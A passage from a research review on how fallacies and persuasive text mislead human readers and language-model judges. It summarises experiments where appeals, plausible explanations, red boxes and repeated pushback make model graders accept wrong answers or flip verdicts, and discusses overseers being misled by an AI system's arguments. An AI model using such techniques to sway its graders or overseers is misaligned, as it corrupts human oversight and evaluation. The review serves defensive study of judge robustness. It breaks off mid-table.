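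The few other experiments on straw men have had mixed results. Jennifer Schumann and colleagues, whose work Younis reviews, found that people agreed less with speakers who used straw men than with comparable speakers who argued fairly. People found the straw men even less acceptable when the speaker introduced them with the French word *puisque* ("since"). Schumann and colleagues think the word may have alerted readers to a possible misquotation.

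George Bizer and colleagues, however, found a case where a straw man worked. They asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate among participants who thought the election was in a distant state, and not among those who thought it was in their own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. The dual-process theories predict this, because noticing a straw man requires comparing two statements, and someone with no stake in the election has little reason to make that effort.

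### Whose side the argument is on

People's politics can affect their ratings of arguments far more than a fallacy does. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) recruited 20 people with left-wing views and a strong interest in politics. Participants saw 30 exchanges, each with a left-wing argument and a right-wing reply or the reverse. In 20 of the exchanges, the reply was a straw man, usually an exaggeration of the original argument. For example, the reply to a call to do more for refugees was that the country can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. Participants rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10 and were told to ignore their own opinions.

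| Average rating of the reply | Left-wing reply | Right-wing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | 6.01 | 2.50 |
| No straw man | 7.09 | 3.12 |

Using a straw man lowered a reply's score by 0.85 points on average, while being on the wrong side lowered it by 3.66. Participants gave left-wing straw men almost twice the score of right-wing replies that didn't misrepresent anyone. Part of that gap reflects the materials, because the replies without straw men were on different topics and some were poor in other ways. One, on abortion, ended with "Don't use the gender card to justify murder."

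An interviewer then asked participants to explain each rating. They mentioned the distortion for fewer than half of the straw men. They were no more likely to mention it when the straw man came from the right, although they had reason to justify the low scores they had given. This suggests that people can mark an argument down without being able to say what is wrong with it. But the interviewer never asked directly about misrepresentation, so some participants may have noticed it without mentioning it.

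Seremeta and colleagues also tested whether the straw man changed what people remembered. Participants read each exchange on a timer and then answered a yes-or-no question about what the first speaker had said. They made more mistakes when the question used the straw man's exaggerated wording than when it used the original wording. The exaggeration might have replaced the original in their memory, or they might have tended to answer yes when unsure, which was correct only for the original wording.

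For someone who oversees AI systems, being unable to explain a low rating may matter more than the rating itself. Overseers who sense that something is wrong with an argument can reject it, but they can't tell the developers what to fix. And if they already favour the conclusion, that sense may be too weak to affect their decision.

Beyond straw men and personal attacks, research suggests that people also miss flaws in the step from premises to conclusion. When people criticize an argument, they tend to question whether its premises are true more than whether those premises support the conclusion. They do better when asked to rate the two separately. An argument whose premises are true but don't support its conclusion may therefore be harder to catch than one with a false premise.

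### Emotional wording

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether language models could make fallacies harder to spot by adding emotion without changing the reasoning. They started with 200 short arguments from educational websites, which overgeneralized, attacked a person, appealed to popularity, mistook a coincidence for a cause, or argued in a circle. Four language models then produced 800 emotional versions in three ways:

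- **Loaded words** replace or add individual words. "People who don't like K-pop are racist" becomes "People who hate K-pop are racist".
- **Imagery** adds a mental picture. An argument that ferrets must be good pets because more people are keeping them gains a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room.
- **Storytelling** adds a personal anecdote, such as a visit to a haunted hotel in support of the claim that paranormal activity is real.

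Three people judged each argument, choosing which of the five fallacies it contained, or "none", and rating how convincing it was from 1 to 5. They labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious and about 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional versions. Chen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines how many examples of each type people find with how often they are right when they name it, and has a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.56 for the originals to about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%.

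The emotional versions were hardly more convincing, with an average increase of only 0.04 standard deviations. The three methods also had different effects on detection and persuasion:

| Version | F1 score for naming the fallacy | Convincingness, in standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | +0.012 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | +0.096 |

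Loaded words hid the type of fallacy about as well as stories did, and hid it best for three of the four models. Chen and colleagues suggest that a story leaves the original argument intact beside the new material, whereas loaded words are scattered through the argument and make the faulty step harder to pick out. But loaded words also made arguments slightly less convincing than the originals, perhaps because readers found the wording off-putting. They would therefore rank among the most dangerous devices in an experiment that measured only detection, and as harmless in one that measured only persuasion.

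The loss of detection, from 91% to 86%, may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the rewritten arguments and found that the models had preserved the original fallacy in 89% of them. In some of the others, a reader who disagreed with the original label could have been right about the new text. Also, because all the arguments were fallacious, the drop doesn't show whether readers became worse at telling good arguments from bad or just more willing to accept any argument.

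Emotional wording had only a small effect on persuasion, but readers gave 59% of the arguments the lowest possible rating for convincingness, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5. The effect might be larger for an argument that readers were already inclined to believe.

Arguments in which readers saw no fallacy scored about 0.9 standard deviations above average for convincingness. This could be because missing the flaw makes people believe the argument, or because people who already find an argument convincing look less hard for a flaw. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

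The same problem affects the results on readers' feelings. The models often failed to produce the intended emotion, so Chen and colleagues asked readers what they felt. Readers who reported fear had an F1 score of 0.28 and those who reported sadness 0.34, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing and 0.53 for those who reported enjoyment. Readers who reported any of the three emotions also found the arguments more convincing. Fear might make people less critical, but an argument might also frighten people more because they find it convincing.

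### Flattering and insulting metaphors

*An Experimental Study on the Evaluation of Metaphorical Ad Hominem Arguments* (Ervas and Mosca, 2024) asked 40 Italian speakers to judge 24 short arguments that described a person with a familiar metaphor, an original one or plain words. One argument was that friendships don't last a lifetime because the friend who says they do "is a harpy". Ervas and Mosca expected insulting metaphors to be the most persuasive, since negative descriptions tend to have a stronger emotional effect.

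They found the opposite. Participants believed the conclusion more when the metaphor was positive, and negative metaphors helped them notice the fallacy. The result is a little hard to interpret because the positive arguments are strange. One says that a grandmother who recommends thinking for oneself "is a support", and concludes that nobody should think for themselves. Being supportive is no reason to reject her advice, so the pleasant wording may have distracted people from an argument that made no sense.

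*Metaphors and Linguistic Intimacy in Ad Populum Arguments* (Ervas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect extends beyond personal attacks to arguments that a claim is true because many people accept it. Original and negative metaphors made participants less likely to accept the conclusion as logical. Familiar and positive metaphors made them feel closer to the group that held the view, and so more willing to agree with it.

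In these experiments, open insults, loaded words and negative metaphors seemed to make people more suspicious or less convinced, while friendly wording attracted less scrutiny. So an AI system trained to win approval would have little reason to be abusive.

### Whether thinking harder helps

If people accept fallacies because they don't think enough, they should accept more of them when they answer quickly. An experiment tested this with 58 Finnish volunteers, who classified everyday arguments as strong or weak by moving a mouse to one of two buttons. One of the weak arguments was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress. After 60 arguments, the experimenters told 30 participants to go by their first impressions and the other 28 to think as carefully as they could.

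The first group sped up and the second slowed down, but the instructions made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants who relied on first impressions seemed to call more arguments strong, whether or not they were fallacies, but the shift was small enough to be chance. If real, it would mean that they had a lower threshold for calling an argument strong, with no clear loss in their ability to tell fallacies from other arguments.

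When participants chose the wrong button, their mouse cursor tended to drift towards the correct one on the way, whereas it moved more directly when they chose correctly. The experimenters concluded that people often have a correct intuition about an argument even when they misjudge it. But some arguments may have been harder than others, which would lead to both more hesitation and more mistakes.

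Participants made few mistakes, so there was little room for careful thought to help. Many were students, and participants had explicit instructions to look for weak justifications. Bizer and colleagues found that involvement did matter in a quite different task, reading a candidate's speech about an election in another state.

The kind of flaw may also explain the difference. A reader can often see at a glance that a claim about cat owners doesn't follow, but catching a straw man takes more effort because the reader has to remember what the opponent said and compare it with the new version. If this explanation is right, extra time should help people most with flaws that depend on information elsewhere in the text, such as a misquotation or a conclusion that goes beyond an earlier table.

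People tolerate fallacies more in a quarrel than in a discussion meant to convince someone. They recognize more fallacies when researchers ask them to consider the opposite view or when taking part in a dialogue. An overseer who reads an AI system's answer alone, with no opposing case, lacks some of this help.

### Slippery slopes and reasonable persuasion

A slippery slope argument can persuade people because they correctly expect that accepting one case will make them more likely to accept similar ones. Adam Corner and colleagues, including Hahn and Oaksford, tested this by asking people to decide whether a region deserved the status of "Outstanding Natural Beauty". In one version, participants learned about a place with 224 species of large animals and then judged another with 179. They tended to say that the second place should qualify if the first had qualified and the two were similar.

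When the two places were very different, participants initially rejected the second. But some changed their minds after learning that a place in between had qualified, which is the process that slippery slope arguments warn about.

Other participants judged slippery slope arguments about the same kind of decision and found the arguments stronger when the cases were similar, which matched how people actually decided. Someone who accepts such an argument may be predicting accurately what a committee or a public will do once it has approved the first step.

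This is a problem for any experiment that counts agreement with a slippery slope argument as an error. If a model judge accepts such arguments as often as people do, the two might share a weakness, or they might both be right about how categories expand. To find out which, an experimenter would have to include slippery slope arguments whose predicted outcome is unlikely and see whether the model and people accept those less often.

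### Are textbook fallacies too easy?

Much of this research may overestimate how well people resist bad arguments in ordinary life, because it tests them on textbook fallacies. Textbook writers choose examples that make the flaw obvious, while people who want to mislead others try to hide it.

The way researchers select their materials gives the objection some force, because it can exclude difficult arguments that people meet in everyday life. In the Finnish experiment, three experts in argumentation and philosophy first reviewed 63 fallacies and 57 arguments written to be reasonable. The experimenters' main analysis dropped any argument that an expert found hard to assess or that the experts disagreed about. This removed 10 of the fallacies and almost half (28) of the reasonable arguments, though the experimenters got the same pattern of results when they put these back.

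Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested disguised fallacies more directly. They wrote personal attacks that looked like fair questions about someone's expertise. In one dialogue, a museum curator says a renovated building is in excellent shape and safe to reopen. A journalist replies that a curator may know about art but doesn't know about building safety. This would be a fair response if the curator had said "trust me, I'm a curator", but the curator made no such appeal.

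People rated undisguised attacks as unreasonable, but on average they rated the disguised ones as neither reasonable nor unreasonable. The disguise clearly reduced disapproval, but readers may not have been making a mistake. The curator gave little support for the claim about safety beyond the curator's word, and the journalist had some reason to ask how a curator would know. The experiment also didn't measure whether the journalist's reply changed anyone's mind about the building.

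*Argument Stretching* did measure changes in opinion, in three experiments with political arguments that were only slightly invalid. Such arguments are closer to what politicians actually say than most textbook examples are. The stretched arguments reduced support for both the policy and the politician. Its proposed explanation is that people form a bad impression of a stretched argument even when they aren't asked to look for flaws, and that this makes them less satisfied with the politician's case as a whole.

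These results suggest that hiding a fallacy can stop people from calling it unreasonable, but that even a slight flaw can reduce support for the speaker. They don't show what happens when readers notice nothing. Support could fall on average because some readers noticed the flaw and reacted strongly against it, even if others missed it and found the argument persuasive.

An unfamiliar subject may hide a misleading argument better than careful wording does. Anyone can see that a friend's bad temper has no bearing on whether friendships last, and readers need only the original statement to check a straw man. But a reader who knows nothing about clinical trials can't tell a careless trial from a thorough one. These experiments mostly avoid such subjects so that every participant can follow the arguments. People may therefore be considerably easier to mislead about an AI system's technical work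 than about pets, charities or a neighbour's driving.

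## Experiments that plant misleading arguments before model judges

An experimenter can show a model judge the same answer with and without a misleading argument, and the judge keeps no memory of the first showing. This makes an argument's effect much easier to measure in models than in people. The most informative experiments use answers that the experimenter knows to be right or wrong, and change only the text around them.

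### Debates with a fallacious persuader

In an early experiment on models and fallacies, *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 try to persuade another model to accept a controversial claim in a debate of up to ten rounds. The 100 topics had no right answers, and each had two opposing claims, such as that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies such as personal attacks, straw men and false dilemmas.

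GPT-3.5 agreed with 37% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it argued without a helper. For GPT-4, the figures were 67% and 37%. (The paper's abstract says that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these rates give increases of 28% and 81%.) Merely having a helper doesn't seem to explain the gap. Payandeh and colleagues also tried a helper that supplied fair arguments, and GPT-4 accepted 28% of the claims only from the fallacious persuader and less than 1% only from the fair one.

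The 67% is more worrying because the claims come in opposing pairs. A judge that never accepted both sides of a topic could agree with at most 100 of the 200 claims. GPT-4 agreed with about 134, so on at least 34 topics it must have accepted whichever claim the persuader was defending. If the two claims exclude each other, as "legal" and "illegal" do, it was wrong about one of them.

It is less clear that the fallacies persuaded the model. The helper's instructions listed "False information" among the fallacies, so the helper could also invent facts. A judge that gives some weight to an invented fact it can't check isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Payandeh and colleagues mention that personal attacks seemed to work especially well, but they give no figures. One was that the model, as an AI, had only a limited understanding of human suffering.

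### Appeals added to wrong mathematics

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of appeal on mathematical solutions, whose correctness doesn't depend on who endorses them or how hard the writer worked. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six collections, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. Fourteen model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal.

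The table covers the four judges with complete scores in the paper's main results: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model. Each appeal has 24 cases, one for each judge on each of the six collections.

| Appeal | What the added text says | Cases in which the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases | Average change for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
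| Consistency | The judge has supported this kind of reasoning before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort and trusts the judge to reflect it | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% | 0.0% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has validated the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to recognize the reasoning | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% | −1.1% |
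| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | The writer worked under difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues average only the cases in which an appeal raised the score, so every appeal appears to help. Averaged over all 24 of their published changes, appeals to pity and to the majority lower scores slightly. GPT-4o lowered its scores in response to the majority appeal on all six collections.

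Even the strongest appeal raised scores by only 3.2%, which is about a tenth of a point on a score of 3.5. Without any appeal, the judges gave the wrong solutions average scores between about 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some of this may be fair partial credit for a solution with one slip, but it is far more than any appeal added. Because all the solutions were wrong, the experiment can't show whether the appeals made the judges more lenient in general or worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

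The appeal to consistency may work partly because the judge can't check it. A teacher would know whether they had approved similar work before, but a model judge usually starts each grading task with no record of earlier ones.

Appeals had more influence when combined. For the smaller Qwen model, consistency alone raised scores by 2% to 3%, while consistency and identity together raised them by 6% to 11%. Appeals could also break ties. When this model compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, adding a consistency appeal to one solution in each pair raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. Almost all the extra wins came from comparisons that had been ties, so the other solution's win rate hardly changed.

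Hwang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same model. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened the effect of some appeals, including consistency, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking it to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to strengthen the effect, because the model often included the appeal in its justification.

### Plain explanations

A worked solution is an argument for its answer. Hwang and colleagues always showed the solution, so they couldn't measure how much it contributed. Cai and colleagues measured the effect of an explanation by giving judges an answer to a question about an image and varying only whether an explanation came with it.

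The study used 180 questions about charts, medical scans and images that tend to mislead models, and paired 96 with wrong answers and 84 with right ones. Fourteen judges saw the image and rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations for the answers, most of them 80 to 100 words long. Some were plain justifications, some were the reasoning that had produced the answer, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.

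Cai and colleagues also included two controls. One was an empty explanation, a generic paragraph about examining "key visual elements" with no mention of the question. The other was a mismatched explanation, taken from the reasoning for a different question of the same type.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
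| Reasoning behind the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasion techniques (average of 41) | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

An ordinary explanation made the judges accept about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers, and deliberate persuasion had no larger effect. Cai and colleagues call this "plausibility capture". The explanation has to support the particular answer. In the controls, empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter and mismatched ones made them much stricter.

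The judges also accepted about 11 more of every 100 right answers. In signal detection terms, their criterion became more lenient, and their discriminability showed no clear change on average. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

Explanations could even reverse confident verdicts. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when an explanation was added. They accepted it 10% of the time when the explanation was empty, which is a rough estimate of how often their verdicts change without any argument.

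Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from misleading arguments. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but still accepted about 6 more of every 100 wrong answers when the explanations were added.

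Visual emphasis also misled judges. On another set of questions, about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, judges rejected 50.3%. The box was not evidence that the answer was right, since wrong answers had one too.

The effect may be larger in ordinary use, where judges usually see an answer and its explanation as one continuous response. The main experiment kept them separate. Merging them increased the explanation's effect on the average rating of a wrong answer from about 0.14 to between 0.20 and 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1.

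### What rhetoric adds to an explanation

Surprisingly, 41 persuasion techniques misled the judges no more than a plain justification did. To check that the techniques had made the explanations more rhetorical, Cai and colleagues had three language models rate them from 1 to 5 for features such as flattery, urgency and appeals to emotion. All 41 techniques scored higher than the plain justifications, but the ratings did not correlate with how far each technique misled the judges. Threats, which had the highest rating, reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while packing in as much information as possible, which had the lowest, reduced it by 14.4.

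The experiment shows only that mild rhetoric adds little to a good explanation. The writer had instructions to keep the original evidence, so each persuasive version still contained a plausible explanation. The rhetoric was also mild, with no technique averaging above 3 out of 5. One text about a chart, for example, just described its method as a "common-sense way of reading the graph". Strong rhetoric without an explanation might have a different effect.

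The results for mathematics fit this interpretation. Hwang and colleagues added their appeals to a complete worked solution, and the appeals changed the score by only a few percent.

### Two judges that resisted, and some remedies

Two of the 14 judges didn't accept more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63% and 68% with one. It responded little to any kind of text, and even mismatched explanations affected it less than they affected any other judge.

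GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 34% and 39% with one. It also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, an empty explanation gave it a similar improvement, so the content of the explanations can't fully account for it. On the photograph questions, though, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

Skill at the task doesn't explain the resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 65% of the questions correctly and Luna 47%. Gemini 3 Flash did better than both, at 74%, but a plain explanation still reduced the share of wrong answers it rejected from 41% to 33%.

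Cai and colleagues tested five remedies on ten judges. Each remedy added one sentence to the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, increasing the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with giving it explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first increased rejection by 13%. Warning it that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive helped less.

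The instruction to be conservative didn't work for every model. With it, Gemma 3-12B rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, which was more than it rejected when it saw no explanation. InternVL3.5-8B rejected one point fewer than it did without the instruction. Anyone who uses such an instruction would need to test it on their own judge.

### Disputing a verdict

In the experiments on mathematics and images, judges read the argument before giving a verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested what happens when someone disputes the verdict afterwards. Nine models made judgments such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then argued for the opposite verdict for up to ten turns, whether or not the first was right.

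The table shows how often judges changed their verdict when they had only two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

| Challenge | Changed after one turn | Changed after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt, with no argument | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Three reviewers who supposedly all disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% |

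For comparison, trivial changes such as asking the same question again altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. After ten turns, repeated doubt had changed about as many verdicts as a counterargument, even though it gave the judge no reason to reconsider. Much of a counterargument's effect may therefore come from the disagreement itself.

The invented consensus was the strongest scripted challenge, but it included three arguments, each by a different model, while the counterargument challenge had one. Judges might have responded to the extra arguments as well as to the claim that everyone disagreed.

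*Jagged Judges* also reports that most verdict changes went from right to wrong, with 56% to 63% doing so under the scripted challenges and 70% under the adaptive persuader. A judge that gets 60% of the items right and then changes verdicts at random will also go from right to wrong in 60% of its changes. The figures for the scripted challenges may therefore only show that judges give in to pressure largely regardless of whether their verdicts are right, not that wrong conclusions are especially persuasive.

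The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks, which probably increased the rates of changed verdicts. On an ordinary sample of one dataset, scripted challenges changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. Adaptive persuasion was about equally effective on both. When three different models tried in turn, at least one changed the verdict on about 70% of items.

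The invented consensus changed 37% of the models' verdicts on items where three human annotators had disagreed, and still changed 27% where the annotators had been unanimous. Judges are presumably easier to sway on items that people also find hard.

### Whether models persuade themselves best

If a model trains against a judge from its own family, it might be unusually good at finding arguments that sway that judge. *Jagged Judges* tested three models as adaptive persuaders, with mixed results:

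| Persuader | Against itself | Against others in its family | Against other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

These rates suggest that Claude Opus is good at exploiting its own weaknesses and Grok isn't, but they also depend on how easily each judge changes its verdict. Averaged over all the challenges, Grok 4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, the most of any judge, while the two Claude models kept only 51%. Claude may have been good at persuading itself because it is easy to persuade. A fairer test would compare different persuaders against the same judge.

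### Judges that hear both sides

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 judge set-ups, including some models at two reasoning settings, decided the cases. The cases have no agreed right answers, so the experiment measures only persuasion.

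Suttle and Lillis measured how much a verdict depended on which model wrote the argument. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Each advocate argued both sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should split its verdicts about evenly, giving a p near 0. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, p is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means that the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%, depending on the judge. (With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, so part of the lowest score is probably chance.)

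A low score can mean that a judge holds firm views or that it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting had one of the lowest scores, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides. For most of the larger models, the swap changed 11% to 26% of verdicts.

To separate the two explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave each judge a single argument for the side it had rejected. One version showed the judge the case and the argument without its earlier verdict. The other included the verdict and presented the argument as someone's reply to it in a conversation.

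| Judge | Changed when it saw the case afresh | Changed when it also saw its earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano was easy to persuade when it was shown only one side. The Claude models changed their verdicts far more often when the argument came as a reply to their own verdict, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to a tendency to agree with users that models acquire in training. GPT-5.1 did the opposite and kept its verdict.

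A model that gives way when a user disputes its verdict may still judge an argument sensibly if it reads the argument before giving a verdict. Most automated graders give a single verdict and receive no objections, so the experiments with explanations are more relevant to them.

### Which features of legal arguments mattered

Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that judges responded to what the arguments said. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, then set each one against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, taking between 51% and 68% of the verdicts. The advantage was small, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant, but an advantage in all eight pairings would be unlikely by chance.

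All four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano on its higher setting preferred the side that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on low reasoning preferred the side that made fewer. For the other judges, the difference in win rates was not statistically significant. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, some models may treat the sheer number of arguments as a cue, as a hurried reader might.

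The judges also tended to favour submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law over those that relied on its purpose, its fit with other laws or earlier cases. This doesn't show that arguments about purpose are weak, because advocates may turn to them when the wording is against them and the case is already harder to win.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments for persuasiveness. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, and it was also the most successful advocate before the model judges. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their judgments are a poor standard for deciding whether the models' preferences are strange.

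### Whether some forms are reliably stronger

Several forms of misleading argument appear in more than one experiment, and their ranking differs between experiments. In the table below, larger numbers always mean that the judges were easier to sway. The figures for image questions show how many more of every 100 wrong answers the judges accepted with an explanation than without one. The average of these figures across all techniques was 12.7.

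| Form | Wrong mathematics: change in score | Image questions: extra wrong answers accepted | Disputed verdicts: changed after ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or authority | +1.5% | 13.9 (expert), 11.8 (authority) | 26% |
| Agreement of others | −0.7% | 11.2 | 44% |
| Flattery | +0.4% | 14.3 | – |
| Reciprocity | +2.2% | 14.2 | – |
| Emotion | −1.0% (pity) | 13.5 (negative), 9.1 (positive) | – |

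Appeals to the agreement of others were among the weakest for mathematics and images, but they were the strongest scripted challenge to a verdict. A bare claim that 93% of people agree gives a judge little evidence in mathematics, where it can check the working. Three reviewers who each give a reason provide more evidence, especially on a borderline question about harm. Both are labelled "appeal to the majority", so ranking arguments by label would hide this difference. Hahn and Oaksford's theory predicts a similar difference for people, because it ties the strength of an argument to its content.

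Cai and colleagues provide the best test of a general ranking, since they compared 41 techniques on the same questions. Individual judges hardly agreed on which techniques worked best, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.15 (1 would be perfect agreement). Even a single judge's ranking changed when Cai and colleagues used a second set of texts, written without seeing the image. The typical correlation between a judge's two rankings was 0.24.

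The averages still show a weak pattern. Averaging over 14 judges removes much of the noise, and the published averages for the two sets of texts correlate at about 0.8. Positive emotional appeals, scarcity and testimonials from non-experts were at or near the bottom in both sets. But the range is narrow. In the set whose writer could see the image, the weakest technique made judges accept 9 more of every 100 wrong answers, and the strongest 15 more. The average ranking would be little help in choosing a technique to fool a particular judge, and filtering out the top techniques wouldn't make a judge safe.

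*Jagged Judges* found more consistency, with most models vulnerable to the same kinds of pressure from one task to another. But its six kinds of pressure ranged in intensity from mild doubt to an adaptive opponent, and differences that large could produce a stable ranking even if different forms of argument fooled different judges.

Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that meaningless strings of text can also raise a model judge's scores. These strings aren't arguments, so they aren't evidence about fallacies, and we can probably learn little from them about human weaknesses.

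### Newer models and models that reason

Newer and larger models aren't consistently harder to sway. In the debates with a fallacious persuader, GPT-4 was persuaded more often than the older GPT-3.5. The appeals added to mathematics affected GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, but they raised the scores given by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those given by the 8-billion-parameter version. When pressed to change their verdicts, GPT-5 kept 42% of them on average, GPT-5.2 70% and GPT-5.4 59%.

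Large commercial models seem to resist one-sided arguments better than small open ones. The eight open models that Cai and colleagues tested accepted about 20 more of every 100 wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Four of the six commercial models accepted between 4 and 13 more, and the other two resisted. The legal judges differed in a similar way when they were given only one side. The open models in both experiments were mostly small, so size may matter more than whether a model is open.

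Models may also be learning to distrust the more obvious appeals. GPT-4o gave lower scores to solutions that claimed popular support or asked for pity, much as people think less of a speaker who attacks openly. A plausible explanation gives a judge less reason for suspicion. Even GPT-5.4, a later model, rejected fewer wrong answers about images when they came with a plain explanation (27%, down from 35%).

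Reasoning before answering may help judges resist pressure. The three judges that kept the most verdicts in *Jagged Judges* were the only three run with reasoning switched on. They came from just two companies, so something else about those models could be responsible. A closer comparison comes from Grok 4.1, which kept 65% of its verdicts without reasoning and 81% with it.

Other experiments give weaker evidence that reasoning makes judges harder to mislead. Among the legal judges, versions with more reasoning were less persuadable in only 19 of 30 comparisons. Asking the smaller Qwen model to explain its scores made the appeals in mathematics more effective. This may be because it was an older model that just wrote out a justification, while newer reasoning models are trained extensively to check their own work.

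It is still unclear whether plausible explanations mislead judges less when the judges reason more. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting available, so their results may overstate how easily explanations mislead the same models at higher settings. In a separate test, they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

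## Direct comparisons: the same arguments shown to people and models

Separate experiments on people and on models can't show whether the two share weaknesses, because the arguments differ as well as the readers. If people dislike a personal attack in a conversation about cars and a model is persuaded by one in a debate about AI, the difference could come from the readers or the attacks. A few studies avoid this problem by giving people and models the same texts.

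*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how planted errors, fake references and rich formatting affect human and model judges. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that misinformation and signs of authority can sway both. Researchers have since compared people and models on whole chatbot responses, logic puzzles and debates, but the experiment in *Label Over Logic?* gives the most detailed comparison by type of fallacy.

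### News comments with known fallacies

In the experiment, 505 participants in the United States each read 32 comments on news articles about fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights and the environment. They rated how logically accurate the reasoning was from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Half the comments contained one of eight fallacies. These included the slippery slope, the false dilemma and the appeal to authority, all discussed earlier. They also included the hasty generalization, which draws a general conclusion from a few cases, and appeals to nature and to tradition, which treat something as good because it is natural or long established.

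Three models released in 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the same comments on the same scale. The experimenters also varied what they told readers about who wrote the comments. The table shows the average ratings from readers who were told nothing about the writer.

| Reader | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
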